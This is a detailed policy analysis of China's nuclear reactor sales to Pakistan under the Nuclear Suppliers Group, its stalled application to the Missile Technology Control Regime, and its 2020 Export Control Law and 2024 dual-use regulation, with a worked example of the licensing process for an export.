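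At the NSG's meeting in New Zealand that June, the United States and several other members asked China what it was planning. Chinese officials gave only vague assurances that all their exports would follow the guidelines. On 21 September, the Foreign Ministry said the reactors were "based on" an agreement China and Pakistan made in 2003. China also indicated it might see no need for the group's approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Atomic body should address China-Pakistan deal*.

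The claim that China had committed itself in 2003 to build Chashma-3 and Chashma-4 is hard to believe, because its Foreign Ministry would then have had no reason to call reports of a deal baseless in 2006. Joshi notes that the two countries were preparing a deal for more reactors several years before 2008, so they may well have discussed it by 2003, but those talks would not have been a contract to build the reactors.

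Defenders of the sales sometimes rely on different documents. Some cite the civilian nuclear agreement that China and Pakistan signed in September 1986. Patil (2015), an Indian analyst, describes it as having no end date, while a commentary in The Express Tribune says it ran for 30 years. If it ran for 30 years and the two governments did not renew it, it expired in 2016 and could not by itself cover a reactor sold in 2023.

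The United States rejected China's claim from the start. In May 2010 Assistant Secretary of State Robert Blake said in Beijing that China would need an exception from the NSG. That July another official told Congress that the administration had decided to vote against granting one. In March 2011 Blake called the new reactors "inconsistent" with the commitments China had made in 2004. Most NSG members agreed, according to *China Provides Nuclear Reactors to Pakistan* (Hibbs 2013).

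In Wolf's summary, the NSG exemption allowed "the completion of agreements and contracts entered into before NSG membership". China could argue that a general cooperation agreement qualifies and that each new reactor carries it out. But "completion" suggests a defined piece of work. If a framework with no end date were enough, China could sell Pakistan reactors indefinitely, and the requirement for full-scope safeguards would never apply to its main customer outside the NPT.

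Russia stretched the exemption before China did, making a similar argument for reactors it had promised India in 1988, before the NSG adopted the full-scope requirement in 1992. According to CASS, a Pakistani think tank, American officials objected then too, arguing that nobody had signed an official agreement or paid any money. The United States therefore applied much the same test to Russia and China.

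### The seven reactors

These are the reactors that China has built or is building in Pakistan, with sizes in megawatts (MW) of electricity:

| Reactor | Size | Deal | American reading | Chinese reading | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chashma-1 | 325 MW | 31 December 1991; about $500 million | Exempt | Exempt | Operating |
| Chashma-2 | About 300 MW | 5 May 2004 | Exempt | Exempt | Operating |
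| Chashma-3 and Chashma-4 | About 320 MW each | Agreed in 2008, financed from 2010; $1.9 billion | Not exempt | Covered by the 2003 agreement | Operating |
| Karachi-2 and Karachi-3 | About 1,100 MW each | 2013; about $6.5 billion | Not exempt | Covered by an agreement made before 2004 | Operating |
| Chashma-5 | 1,200 MW | June 2023; $4.8 billion | Not exempt | Presumably the same | Under construction |

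China's argument is weak, but it is strongest for Chashma-3 and Chashma-4. They are at the same site as the exempt reactors and about the same size, and the two countries may have been discussing them before China joined the NSG.

It is much harder to argue that a 2003 agreement covers the Karachi reactors. They are about 1,000 km from Chashma, more than three times as large as the reactors there, and of a design that Hibbs described as new in 2013. A contract signed ten years earlier is unlikely to have specified them, so China has to rely on a general promise to cooperate. In August 2016 it still maintained that its sales followed the group's rules, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Supply of nuclear reactors to Pakistan under NSG norms*.

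In a 2013 statement quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *China's Nuke Sales a Go*, the State Department said that newly announced reactors went "beyond cooperation that was 'grandfathered'". The department also urged China to be more open about its plans. American newspapers reported in March 2013 that China and Pakistan had signed a secret reactor agreement the month before. The Congressional Research Service took it to be the formal contract for Chashma-3, but Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, described it as an agreement for a new 1,000 MW reactor.

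China's argument is weakest for Chashma-5, since the two countries signed the deal 19 years after China joined the NSG. Work began with a ceremony on 14 July 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Constructs Nuclear Reactor in Pakistan* (2023). Pakistan's regulator licensed construction in December 2024. Engineers installed the inner dome on 10 November 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Dome installed at Pakistan's Chashma unit 5* (2026). Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif said the work was ahead of schedule, and the reactor should start producing electricity in September 2030.

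In 2011 Joshi thought it would be "extremely difficult" for China to claim that further reactors were covered by an agreement made before 2004. China has since sold Pakistan three more. As of May 2026, the United States still considered only the first two reactors consistent with China's commitments, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### Why nobody stopped the sales

Because the NSG decides by consensus, China could not get an exemption while the United States opposed one, and the other members could not formally declare the sales a breach without China's agreement. China therefore never asked for an exemption, and the group never ruled on whether it needed one. Patil wrote in 2015 that members had failed to agree on whether the grandfathering claim was valid. The group's public statement after its June 2011 meeting did not mention Pakistan's reactors.

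Even a ruling would have carried no penalty. Hibbs told the Washington Free Beacon that because the guidelines were "voluntary understandings of governments", nothing in them prevented the sale of Chashma-3 (*China, Pakistan Reach Nuke Agreement*). The Express Tribune commentary cites a similar remark by Hibbs to defend the sales. But he was describing the lack of enforcement, and he had already written that China agreed in 2004 not to export more reactors to Pakistan.

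American prosecutors had no power to punish companies for supplying the Chashma-2 reactor, but they did enforce US export law against companies that supplied coatings for it. In December 2010 the Shanghai subsidiary of an American paint company pleaded guilty to illegally sending high-performance coatings from the United States to Chashma-2 by way of China. A Chinese nuclear construction company pleaded guilty over similar exports two years later, according to the Congressional Research Service.

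Washington had more leverage in 2015, when its nuclear cooperation agreement with China came up for renewal. The official assessment sent to Congress with the new agreement described China's construction of new reactors in Pakistan as "inconsistent" with its NSG commitments. The two governments renewed the agreement anyway. The United States had used the original agreement in 1997 to obtain China's promises on Iran, but it did not make the renewal depend on similar promises about Pakistan.

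The safeguards on the reactors also weakened the case for a confrontation, because they meant that the sales did not violate the NPT. In March 2011 the IAEA's board approved a safeguards agreement for Chashma-3 and Chashma-4, and no member objected. The State Department argued that the NSG was the right place to settle the dispute, according to the American Foreign Policy Council, but the NSG could not settle it.

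Critics have a better argument in the final document of the 2010 NPT review conference, which was adopted by consensus and reaffirmed that "new supply arrangements" should require full-scope safeguards. According to NDTV, a 2016 Arms Control Association report cited this text against China. The document is a political commitment, like the NSG guidelines, and China could again answer that its arrangement with Pakistan was not new.

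The reactors probably add little directly to Pakistan's arsenal. Joshi cites Indian analysts who thought that Pakistan's weapons depended on its enrichment plant at Kahuta, its plutonium reactors at Khushab and its uranium supply, rather than on Chashma. India asked China for "clarity and transparency" but did not publicly oppose the deal. The reactors still carry some risk of helping the weapons program indirectly. Wolf told the House committee that the Chashma project would bring Chinese and Pakistani scientists together, and that China would have to make sure they did not exchange the wrong information. But the deal mainly damaged the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rule, and it is harder for governments to object strongly to that than to a shipment of bomb parts.

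Joshi thinks the United States also needed Pakistan's help against the Taliban and Al-Qaeda, and China's support for tougher sanctions on Iran. In public, Blake balanced his criticism by saying the United States supported Pakistan's efforts to develop its energy supply.

### The exemption for India

China's most effective political argument was India's exemption from the NSG's full-scope requirement. Like Pakistan, India has nuclear weapons, never joined the NPT and keeps some facilities closed to inspectors. In July 2005 the United States said it would seek nuclear trade with India, and in 2008 it persuaded the NSG to grant the exemption. China went along with the decision but told the group it favoured "non-discrimination". Pakistan wanted the same treatment, but Washington refused, largely because A. Q. Khan had admitted supplying nuclear secrets to other countries, according to The Express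 Tribune's *West queries China over Pakistan nuclear ties*.

A little over a month before the NSG granted the exemption, the Congressional Research Service (2008) reported that some experts were concerned the Indian deal could lead suppliers such as China to justify sales to Pakistan. Chinese officials later cited the Indian deal in defence of their own.

Pakistan also objected to the deal on military grounds. Its nuclear command authority said in 2010 that imported fuel would let India save its domestic uranium for weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons* (2016) found that the deal had apparently made more Indian uranium available for weapons.

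The usual reply is that the United States, unlike China, got the rule changed before acting. The Indian deal went through the NSG, the IAEA and the American and Indian legislatures before suppliers signed specific contracts. China never asked the NSG for a similar exemption for Pakistan, and instead claimed an old one that most other members thought had expired. The 2008 exemption applies only to India, so it gives China no legal basis for supplying Pakistan.

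This is a good answer to the claim that the two cases are equivalent, but it is less convincing against the charge of double standards. The United States could follow the procedure because it had the influence to get every member's approval, and it had already said it would vote against an exemption for Pakistan. Hibbs noted that most NPT members, including some in Western Europe, had reservations about the Indian exemption too.

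It is also unclear how far the Indian deal caused the Pakistani one. Joshi reports that Pakistan wanted to finalise its deal in 2006, but China preferred to wait and see whether the Indian agreement would get through. That fits the Foreign Ministry's denial in 2006 and the agreement of October 2008. But China and Pakistan had wanted more reactors before anyone proposed an exemption for India. The exemption probably made the plan politically much easier for China to carry out, rather than creating it.

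In 2011 Hibbs and two Carnegie colleagues proposed that the NSG set criteria by which any country without full-scope safeguards could qualify for civilian nuclear trade. Pakistan would then have had a legitimate way to obtain reactors, and the group's members would have got something in return. Hibbs warned that otherwise the group would drift into a "don't-ask-don't-tell policy" of tacitly accepting China's claim, which is roughly what happened.

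### What membership changed

Joining the NSG changed how China justifies its sales to Pakistan. In 1992 a Chinese official rejected full-scope safeguards outright. Since 2004 China has accepted the requirement in principle and argued that Pakistan is an exception. It also faces questions at the group's meetings, though it has answered them vaguely.

The full-scope safeguards requirement affects few of China's potential customers, because almost every country that might buy a reactor belongs to the NPT and already accepts such safeguards. The nuclear-armed states outside the treaty are India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan, and of these only Pakistan has regularly bought Chinese reactors. The requirement therefore has very little effect on China's reactor sales elsewhere, and China has not applied it to Pakistan, where it would have restricted them.

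China has kept selling reactors to Pakistan, but its reasons have changed. In the early 1990s its officials said that they needed the business. By 2010 China was financing about 80 percent of the $1.9 billion cost of Chashma-3 and Chashma-4, and it later reportedly lent $6.5 billion for the reactors at Karachi. China would not have lent Pakistan most of the price if it had still been short of hard currency. Joshi thinks that China mainly wanted to support an ally against India and to balance India's growing ties with the United States. China also used the sales to showcase its nuclear industry, since the Karachi reactors were the first exports of its Hualong One design.

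In 2011 Carnegie's analysts argued that Chashma-3 and Chashma-4 would cover only a fifth of Pakistan's power shortage, but by November 2026 the country's six working reactors, all Chinese, produced about 17 percent of its electricity. China would now find it much harder to withdraw, because the reactors will need fuel and maintenance for decades.

China's record on nuclear exports outside Pakistan improved, but much of the improvement came before it joined the group in 2004. A US intelligence report that year said Beijing had "largely curtailed" officially approved nuclear assistance to most countries. After joining, China kept its control lists up to date and revised its nuclear list in January 2016. The Arms Control Association's 2016 report acknowledged this progress but still gave China an F for nuclear-related export controls because of the reactors in Pakistan and sales of missile technology.

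Membership did less to improve enforcement against companies. The NSG's guidelines also cover dual-use items, which private traders can sell without any decision by the government. In 2015, 11 years after China joined, Countryman told senators that China still lacked the "bureaucratic enforcement capability" and some of the laws it needed to control dual-use items. He also said China did not yet have enough political commitment to pay for effective controls.

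## The failed bid to join the Missile Technology Control Regime

In September 2004, less than four months after joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), China applied to join the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). It had already copied nearly all of the regime's control list into Chinese law. The members did not admit China, mainly because the United States and others doubted that it would enforce that law. American findings about Pakistan's missile programme suggest that these doubts were justified, although keeping China out has not stopped the transfers.

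### The regulations of August 2002

In November 2000 China promised to publish a missile control list "at an early date". According to the Arms Control Association, the United States was still asking for it in August 2002. Premier Zhu Rongji signed the regulations on 22 August, as Xinhua's *Full Text of China's Regulations on Export Control of Missiles* (2002) records. They took effect immediately.

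The regulations require a licence for everything on a two-part list. Part I covers complete missiles, rockets and drones, and items specially designed for them. It uses the MTCR's threshold of a 500 kg payload and a 300 km range, according to China Daily's *Regulations on Export Control of Missiles and Missile-related Items and Technologies* (2015). Only designated arms companies may export these goods. Part II covers dual-use items such as propellants, guidance components, materials and testing equipment. Exporters of Part II items must register with the trade ministry and show who the buyer is and what the goods are for. The buyer must promise not to use them for any other purpose or pass them on without China's consent.

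The rules apply to gifts, technical cooperation and services as well as sales, so they cover the kind of help with factories that China's 1994 pledge had left out. An exporter who sells without a licence can face criminal charges or a fine of up to five times the illegal income.

The regulations also did not exempt old contracts. At a press briefing that month, a reporter said that China had argued for excluding an existing contract from its 2000 deal with Washington. Liu (2002), in *Briefing by Director General Liu Jieyi on New Export Controls for Missiles*, replied for the Foreign Ministry that every relevant export now needed a licence, whatever the contract's date. Officials could still grant those licences, and Liu pointed out that the MTCR is "a control regime, not a prohibition regime". His description is formally correct, but MTCR members apply a strong presumption against exporting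 complete missiles, and the text of China's regulations contains no such presumption.

Liu said that the Chinese list arranged the items differently from the MTCR's, added some and left out a "very limited number". He said that China did not have some of the missing items and that its experts did not know exactly what others were. The Arms Control Association called the two lists "virtually identical" in 2005. Carlos Sersale di Cerisano, the Argentine diplomat who chaired the MTCR in 2004, said that there had been "a lot of variations" but that experts from both sides had resolved them by June of that year. Differences in the lists were therefore not a serious obstacle by the time China applied.

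The catch-all clause was more open to interpretation. Under Article 16, exporters need a licence for an unlisted item if they know or should know that the buyer will use it "directly in its program" for developing missiles able to deliver weapons of mass destruction. The word "directly" could exclude a machine sold to a workshop that supplies a missile factory. China described the rule more broadly to the United Nations in its *Report of China on implementation of United Nations Security Council resolution 1540* (2004), stating that exporters must apply for a licence whenever they know or should know of "a risk of proliferation".

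In practice, Chinese licensing officials seem to have interpreted the missile controls narrowly. The Arms Control Association found that the "real gap" was China's "markedly slender technical interpretation" of what counted as a military use of dual-use technology, especially for buyers in countries such as Iran. Officials might still treat a sale as civilian even if the item was on the control list and the buyer was suspicious. The association also warned that a 2004 Chinese administrative law might prevent officials from blocking a sale on suspicion alone, which would defeat much of the purpose of a catch-all control.

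### From the first letter to the refusal

At his 2002 briefing, Liu said the MTCR still needed to become more "universal and non-discriminatory". But the regime's Polish chairman, Mariusz Handzlik, invited China to take part. In September 2003, the Chinese government wrote that it was ready to "positively consider" applying. Kerr and Boese report that exploratory talks began on 10 February 2004.

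The first round took place in Paris and the second in Beijing. One meeting dealt with enforcement and the other with the control lists. The MTCR delegation also visited the port of Tianjin to see how customs officers traced containers. Sersale, who led the talks, reported afterwards that China had an export control system.

On 25 May, shortly before the second round ended, China's Ministry of Commerce announced that it had fined two companies for breaking the missile export regulations. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2004), a research centre in California, China had never before publicised a penalty for an export control violation. The ministry gave the companies' home provinces and industries but not their names or the size of the fines. The NSG was to decide on China's membership three days later, so Beijing probably timed the announcement partly for a foreign audience.

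Sources disagree about when China formally applied to the MTCR. The Arms Control Association gives July 2004, and Rediff's *China ready to join MTCR to control missile proliferation* (2004) reports that a Chinese spokesman was already referring to an application on 3 June. But a Chinese government white paper of September 2005 says that China "officially submitted" its application in September 2004. Sersale, who was still chairman at the time, told the Center for Nonproliferation Studies that it came in the middle of that month, after the technical talks. Since the applicant and the regime's chairman agree, September is almost certainly right. The earlier dates may come from statements of interest made during the talks.

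The MTCR's 34 members met in Seoul from 6 to 8 October, about three weeks after China applied. In the weeks before the meeting, the United States imposed sanctions on eight Chinese companies, one explicitly for missile proliferation and the others over unspecified deals with Iran. China's Foreign Ministry called the sanctions "wrong practices" that would not help cooperation.

The official statement by the Missile Technology Control Regime (2004) did not mention China's application. It called on all non-members to follow the regime's guidelines and expressed "serious concern" about missile proliferation in Northeast Asia, the Middle East and South Asia, regions that included several of China's customers. A week later a US official said members had not reached consensus on China because of doubts about its export controls and its behaviour. "They're not there yet," the official said, according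 to the Arms Control Association's *Missile Regime Puts Off China* (2004). Ten other applicants, including Romania, Kazakhstan and Slovenia, also failed to get in.

Sanctions continued while the application was pending. In December 2004 the United States penalised seven Chinese entities, again over Iran. At their meeting in Madrid in September 2005, the members decided not to consider inviting China.

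### Who objected, and on what evidence

The MTCR does not publish its members' positions, so the public knows about the disagreement only from interviews. American officials were the most openly sceptical. A State Department official said in February 2004 that China had "ongoing problems of enforcement and implementation". A European diplomat said the same day that "there are still questions". In 2005 American and British officials told the Arms Control Association that Russia and Britain were more willing than the United States to acknowledge China's progress. But the other members also thought China had to do much more to block sensitive exports.

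Sersale favoured admission. He noted that a single member could block an applicant, and suggested that the disagreement might be over whether export controls had to be "effective". China could show that it had laws, licences and customs equipment, but the sceptics wanted evidence that these stopped sales.

The main evidence against China was its companies' record. The security analyst Victor Zaborsky wrote in SpaceNews that the State Department had sanctioned foreign companies 115 times between January 2001 and April 2005, and that 80 of those sanctions were on Chinese companies. These figures reflect decisions by the United States, the government most opposed to admitting China, and include sanctions unrelated to missiles. They are still hard to dismiss because some large state companies were sanctioned repeatedly.

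There was also evidence that China had too few people and too little information to enforce its rules. According to Zaborsky, the Ministry of Commerce had only seven employees to license all dual-use exports related to weapons of mass destruction and their delivery systems, and they did not check on goods after shipment. China's 2005 white paper says that the government's catalogue of sensitive exports covered 658 items and technologies, but that only 34 percent of them had a customs code. Customs officers would have had difficulty identifying the rest from a shipping declaration.

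China answered critics of its enforcement by saying that it had dealt with "scores of cases" of illegal exports since the end of 2002 and had put the companies involved on a watch list. Other governments could not verify this because China did not publish how many licences it refused or how many violators it prosecuted.

### The argument over admission

Opponents worried that China, as a member, could veto new controls. Members also exchange intelligence about buyers and smuggling networks, and Zaborsky, in *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime?*, asked whether other governments would trust China with it. They had reason not to, because some of it would have concerned China's own state companies and their customers.

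Membership would also have made it easier for China to buy rocket technology. American officials feared that China would use technology acquired for space launches to improve its long-range missiles, and its successful test of a new submarine-launched missile in June 2005 added to their concern. In the 1990s, after failed launches, two American satellite makers had given China rocket design information without the required licences. A congressional report in 1999 concluded that such information would probably reach China's missile programme.

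Another objection was that admission could have weakened the main penalty Washington had used against Chinese missile exporters since 1991, because the American missile sanctions law exempts members of the regime. Zaborsky noted, however, that the United States could still impose certain sanctions on individual companies that broke the rules, even in member states.

Zaborsky nevertheless thought the members should admit China. He argued that excluding it would encourage it to keep selling missile technology, while membership would make its missile and space industries more open to outsiders. The regime had already relaxed its standards by admitting Russia and Ukraine, which did not fully share the founders' aims, and countries such as Iceland that did not export missiles. Sersale agreed that it was "much better to have China in than out", because members would have more chances to influence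 its actions.

Zaborsky also argued that cooperation in space would give Beijing benefits that Washington could withdraw. Most of the Chinese firms under American sanctions did no business with American companies, so the penalties hardly affected them. If China could launch American satellites again or join the International Space Station, a ban would hurt much more. The Clinton administration's National Security Council had proposed a similar bargain in March 1998, under which China would join the MTCR and restrictions on satellite launches would be lifted in return for effective missile export controls.

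This argument is weak because the leverage would have come from the space projects rather than from membership, and Washington was unlikely to offer those projects. Congress had not approved a satellite sale to China since 1998. Zaborsky himself warned that China might get less than it expected, because Brazil had joined the MTCR hoping for space technology and the United States then pressed it to curb its launch programme.

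Membership would have added little to China's obligations. China had already promised to follow the regime's guidelines, and in its October 2004 report to the UN it described its 1992 pledge as covering exports of "missiles and related technologies". Liu's wording two years earlier was narrower and mentioned only missiles. The MTCR has no inspectors, so members would still have had to rely on China's own officials to stop shipments. Until they admitted China, members could at least withhold membership to press for better enforcement, though it is unclear how much China wanted to join.

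### Two regimes, two decisions

The NSG faced a similar choice in the same year and admitted China without first resolving the dispute over reactors for Pakistan. The Bush administration publicly supported China's application, but Zaborsky reports that some officials, including Under Secretary of State John Bolton, privately opposed it. The NSG bid had stronger support than the missile bid, partly because China was already an acknowledged nuclear power. Beijing could also control nuclear exports more easily, since only a few designated companies could make them, while many firms could sell dual-use missile parts.

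In late 2005 Zaborsky used the NSG's experience to argue for admitting China to the MTCR. Critics had predicted that China would obstruct the NSG, but Zaborsky wrote that after 16 months China had been fairly cooperative and its fellow members had no regrets. This judgement was premature. In 2008 China agreed to build two more reactors in Pakistan, and the NSG could not rule against the deal without China's consent. Zaborsky had predicted similar behaviour in the MTCR in 2004, writing that China would probably use the "narrowest possible interpretation" of the rules to save profitable deals.

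The comparison with the NSG gives some support to the MTCR's caution. The NSG gained regular contact with Chinese officials and a member that kept its control lists up to date. But China had already adopted most of the MTCR's list as a non-member, so the MTCR got much of the same benefit without giving China a veto. Neither group found a way to make China restrict supplies to Pakistan.

### Supplies to Pakistan's missile programme after 2001

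Pakistan is a good test of China's promise to follow the MTCR guidelines, because Chinese sales to Pakistan had led to that promise. In September 2001 the United States sanctioned a Chinese company over parts for the Shaheen-1 and Shaheen-2 missiles. The August 2002 regulations gave Beijing clear authority to stop such sales.

The new rules did not have much effect at first. A CIA report quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *China's Endeavors for Arms Control, Disarmament and Non-Proliferation* (2005) said that China was educating companies about the rules, but it found that Chinese entities were still working on missile projects in Pakistan and Iran in the first half of 2003. The State Department found that Chinese entities were still supplying listed missile items to both countries in 2018.

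The United States then imposed three sets of sanctions in less than a year, which the Congressional Research Service describes as follows:

- **20 October 2023:** the State Department penalised three suppliers based in China, which it accused of trying to provide Pakistan with "missile-applicable items" for its ballistic missiles.
- **19 April 2024:** it sanctioned three China-based entities for supplying such items.
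- **12 September 2024:** it sanctioned a Chinese entity for helping Pakistan obtain equipment for testing large-diameter rocket motors.

The last case is the most informative. Large motors propel large missiles, so Pakistan probably wanted the equipment for missiles with a range well above 300 km. The Shaheen-2 is one such missile, although the Congressional Research Service does not say which missile the equipment was for. China's control list has included equipment for testing missiles and rockets since 2002, so Chinese officials very probably had the power to stop this sale under the list or, failing that, the catch-all clause.

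The evidence for the first two cases is thinner. A "missile-applicable" item is useful in a missile but not necessarily on the MTCR's list. If the goods were listed, approving the sales would have been hard to reconcile with the guidelines, which set a strong presumption against exporting any listed item that a government judges to be meant for delivering weapons of mass destruction. If they were not listed, the sales less clearly went against the guidelines. But China's November 2000 pledge not to help "in any way" with nuclear-capable ballistic missiles applied whether or not an item was listed. If the American findings are correct, all three cases involved such help.

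The findings do not show that the Chinese government arranged the sales, and American officials now say that it has ended its direct involvement in missile transfers. It is not publicly known whether the exporters had licences, ignored the requirement or believed that they did not need them. The answer matters for judging Beijing's responsibility, since a licence would mean that officials had approved the sale.

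China has long objected to such sanctions. Liu said in 2002 that they were "not warranted" and that Washington had not given China details of what its companies had supposedly done. The complaint is partly fair, because American notices can be very brief. But it does not explain why most of the missile-related cases Washington raised with Beijing in 2022 were still unresolved the following year.

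Vann Van Diepen, a former senior State Department nonproliferation official, told Politico in 2017 that China had not devoted "the priority, effort, or resources" to stopping such transfers, even if it did not sponsor them. After 20 years, he said, this "becomes a choice". That seems a fair reading of the Pakistani cases. A shortage of trained officials was a plausible excuse in 2002, but by 2024 China had had 22 years to train them.

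The Congressional Research Service's list, updated in May 2026, contains no later American sanctions over Pakistan's missiles. The missile sanctions it records for 2025 all concern Iran. This may be because Washington's priorities changed rather than because the trade stopped. In 2024, according to another State Department report, Chinese firms and individuals were still working to supply programmes in Pakistan and other countries.

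### Where the bid stands

China has never withdrawn its application. A Chinese government white paper, published by China Daily in December 2021, says that China and the MTCR had held five rounds of dialogue since 2004 on China's accession and its missile export controls. As of April 2026, the application "remains under review", according to *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*, a reference page by the American nonproliferation organisation NTI. The regime had 35 members by then, only one more than at the Seoul meeting, so it has become hard for any country to join.

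China's promise to follow the guidelines also has a lower standing than those of some other non-members. According to NTI, the members formally recognise Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia as "unilateral adherents", but NTI says only that China "has agreed to apply" the guidelines.

Since admission requires consensus, the United States could keep China out even if every other member supported its admission. Beijing may also be less interested in joining than it was in 2004. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from the State Council Information Office, accuses a "handful of countries" of restricting developing countries' peaceful use of technology in the name of nonproliferation. Chinese officials made a similar complaint about the MTCR in 1991, before they made any promise to follow it. The white paper also presents China's own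 Export Control Law as the basis of its controls on missile and other sensitive exports.

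## The 2020 Export Control Law and how China has used it

China's first comprehensive Export Control Law took effect on 1 December 2020. It gives the government strong powers, some of them new, to stop Chinese companies from supplying foreign weapons programmes. But since 2023 China has used its export controls most visibly to restrict mineral exports and to ban sales to American, Japanese and European organisations. A Chinese court has jailed people for smuggling metal, but China does not seem to have announced any penalty under the law for supplying a missile or nuclear programme.

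### The system before the law

Before the 2020 law, China controlled sensitive exports through six sets of regulations it had issued since the 1990s. They covered nuclear goods, nuclear dual-use items, arms, missiles, chemicals and biological agents. According to the government's 2021 white paper, *China's Export Controls*, the Ministry of Commerce licensed most dual-use items. It consulted the atomic energy authority on nuclear items, the agriculture and health authorities on biological ones, and the defence industry regulator and a department of the Central Military Commission on missile parts.

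Enforcement was more confused. The Arms Control Association found in 2005 that customs, the police, local governments and the Ministry of Commerce shared responsibility for it, and that it was unclear which should lead a prosecution. The ministry also did not recognise brokers as parties to an export, so the legality of their deals was uncertain. No provision specifically controlled sensitive goods passing through China to another country.

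China did not publish figures on licences and prosecutions, so the system was hard to assess and outsiders could not tell how often officials used the catch-all controls. Known prosecutions were rare, officials still depended mainly on foreign tips, and they seldom checked a buyer before granting a licence. The Ministry of Commerce did not set up a dedicated enforcement team until 2014, 12 years after China issued its missile export regulations.

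Officials were drafting a single export control law by 2005. The State Council consulted the public on it in 2017, according to *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* by NPC Observer, which tracks Chinese legislation. The legislature then debated the bill three times and passed it on 17 October 2020.

### What the law requires

The law covers dual-use items, arms, nuclear goods and anything else that China controls to protect its "national security and interest" or meet its international obligations, according to the official English text in China Justice Observer's *Export Control Law of China (2020)*. It applies to technology, services and technical data as well as goods. Giving a controlled item to a foreigner can count as an export, even if nothing crosses a border.

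Exporters need a licence for everything on the government's control lists. The authorities can also impose temporary controls on unlisted items for up to two years. With the approval of the State Council, and in some cases the Central Military Commission, they can ban exports of a controlled item altogether or to a particular country, organisation or person.

The law's catch-all clause drops the word "directly", which had left a possible loophole in the 2002 missile regulations. An exporter must now apply for a licence if it knows, should know or has heard from the authorities that an unlisted item may contribute to weapons of mass destruction or the means of delivering them. The clause also applies to items that may help terrorists or endanger China's national security or interest, and the national interest ground need not involve weapons.

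As under the missile regulations, exporters must show who will use the goods and for what, and the buyer must promise not to divert them. The proof is a certificate from the buyer or its government. The authorities can put a foreign buyer on a controlled-party list if it breaks these rules, may endanger China's security or interests, or uses the goods for terrorism. Exporters may not trade with a listed buyer without special permission.

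The law's penalties are heavy on paper. A company that exports $1 million of controlled goods without a licence faces a fine of $5 million to $10 million, and the fine doubles if the buyer is on the controlled-party list. The maximum fine under the 2002 missile regulations was five times the illegal income. The 2020 law also lets the authorities refuse a company's licence applications for five years and ban convicted managers from the trade for life. Shippers, banks and online platforms that knowingly help an illegal exporter face fines too. That provision and another on transit and re-export cover much of what was missing in 2005.

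Article 44 makes organisations and people abroad liable if they break the law's rules and so endanger China's security and interests or hinder it in meeting its nonproliferation obligations. Article 48 lets China take countermeasures against any country that harms it "by abusing export control measures". The law does not define abuse, so the government can decide what counts.

The drafters also changed the order of the law's purposes. In LexisNexis' translation of an earlier version, *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China (Draft)*, the first article begins with "international obligations such as nonproliferation" and then mentions state security. The final text puts national security and interests first. This change did not affect anybody's powers, but it fits how China has since used the law.

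### The regulation and single list of December 2024

The State Council's detailed regulations for dual-use items took effect on 1 December 2024, exactly four years after the law did. *China Issues New Regulations on Export Control of Dual-Use Items* (2024), by the international law firm CMS, describes their aim as consolidating a fragmented system. The regulations repealed the separate rules for missile-related, biological, chemical and nuclear dual-use exports and put the Ministry of Commerce in charge of dual-use items in general. Complete missiles moved to the list of military products. The ministry had published a single dual-use control list on 15 November.

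The full text, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, as *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2026), also contains several new powers. The regulation adds weapons of mass destruction to the law's grounds for putting a buyer on the controlled-party list, so the ministry can now list a foreign organisation for using dual-use goods to make missiles that could deliver such weapons. It also provides for a milder watch list for buyers whose identity or purpose officials cannot verify.

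Article 49 of the regulation applies to trade outside China. If a company abroad passes on certain Chinese dual-use items, or foreign products that contain them or depend on Chinese technology, the ministry may require it to follow Chinese rules. The United States has long used similar powers to control semiconductors.

The regulation also limits foreign governments' inspections of Chinese companies. A company must report any foreign request for a visit or inspection connected with export controls, and it needs the ministry's consent to accept one. The fine for accepting without consent can reach 3 million yuan, or about $440,000. China has a reasonable interest in stopping foreign officials from inspecting its companies without its knowledge. But foreign governments have exposed many illegal exports from China, so the rule could also make such exports harder to find.

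CSET's translator notes that the regulation covers transfers from mainland China to Hong Kong, but not from Hong Kong to foreign countries. Many of the companies the United States has sanctioned for supplying Iran's missile programme are in Hong Kong. Article 49, however, seems to let the ministry control re-exports of Chinese goods from Hong Kong if it chooses.

### One export through the licensing system

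Suppose that a Chinese factory wants to sell accelerometers, which are sensors used in both civilian aircraft and missiles, to an engineering company abroad. Under the 2024 regulation, the sale goes through these steps:

1. **Classification:** the factory compares the sensor's performance with the control list. If it cannot tell whether the sensor is on the list, it can ask the Ministry of Commerce. Even if the sensor is not on the list, the factory needs a licence if it should know that the buyer may use it in a weapons programme.
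2. **Application:** the factory submits the contract, a technical description, proof of identity for its managers and documents about the end user and end use. According to the white paper, provincial officials pass applications on to the central government.
3. **Review:** the ministry has 45 working days, or about nine weeks, to decide. It considers national security, China's international commitments, the destination, the buyer and the exporter's record. Time spent on expert advice or site visits does not count towards the limit. The limit also does not apply if the sale is important enough to need the State Council's approval.
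4. **Licence:** a standard licence covers one sale to one end user and lasts up to a year. An exporter with a good internal compliance system and regular customers can get a general licence for repeated sales over as long as three years.
5. **Customs:** the factory shows the licence at the border. If it has no licence and customs has evidence that the goods may need one, officials must question the exporter and hold the goods. SMM's *Directorate General of Customs and Excise Optimizes Customs Inquiry Work* (2025), from a metals information service, reports that customs introduced a formal notice for such inquiries in 2025.
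6. **After shipment:** the factory reports the sensors' arrival, installation and use, and keeps its records for at least five years. The ministry may check on the buyer and can put it on the watch list if it does not cooperate.

This procedure works well for an honest exporter selling a listed product, but less well for the unlisted goods in the trade with Iran, which customs can stop only if it knows about the buyer. The regulation requires the ministry to warn customs when it learns of such cases, so enforcement depends heavily on how actively the ministry looks for them.

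The government can also treat some countries as riskier than others, but by late 2024 it had rarely done so. *China Issues Regulation on Export Control of Dual Use Items* (2024), by the American law firm Orrick, found that China had published lists of dual-use items that exporters could not sell to North Korea and required licences for certain precursor chemicals going to Myanmar, Laos and Afghanistan. China had not announced a risk level or an embargo for any other country, so exporters had no special list for Iran or Pakistan. In December 2024, China published new restrictions on exports to the United States.

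### Controls on gallium, graphite and rare earths

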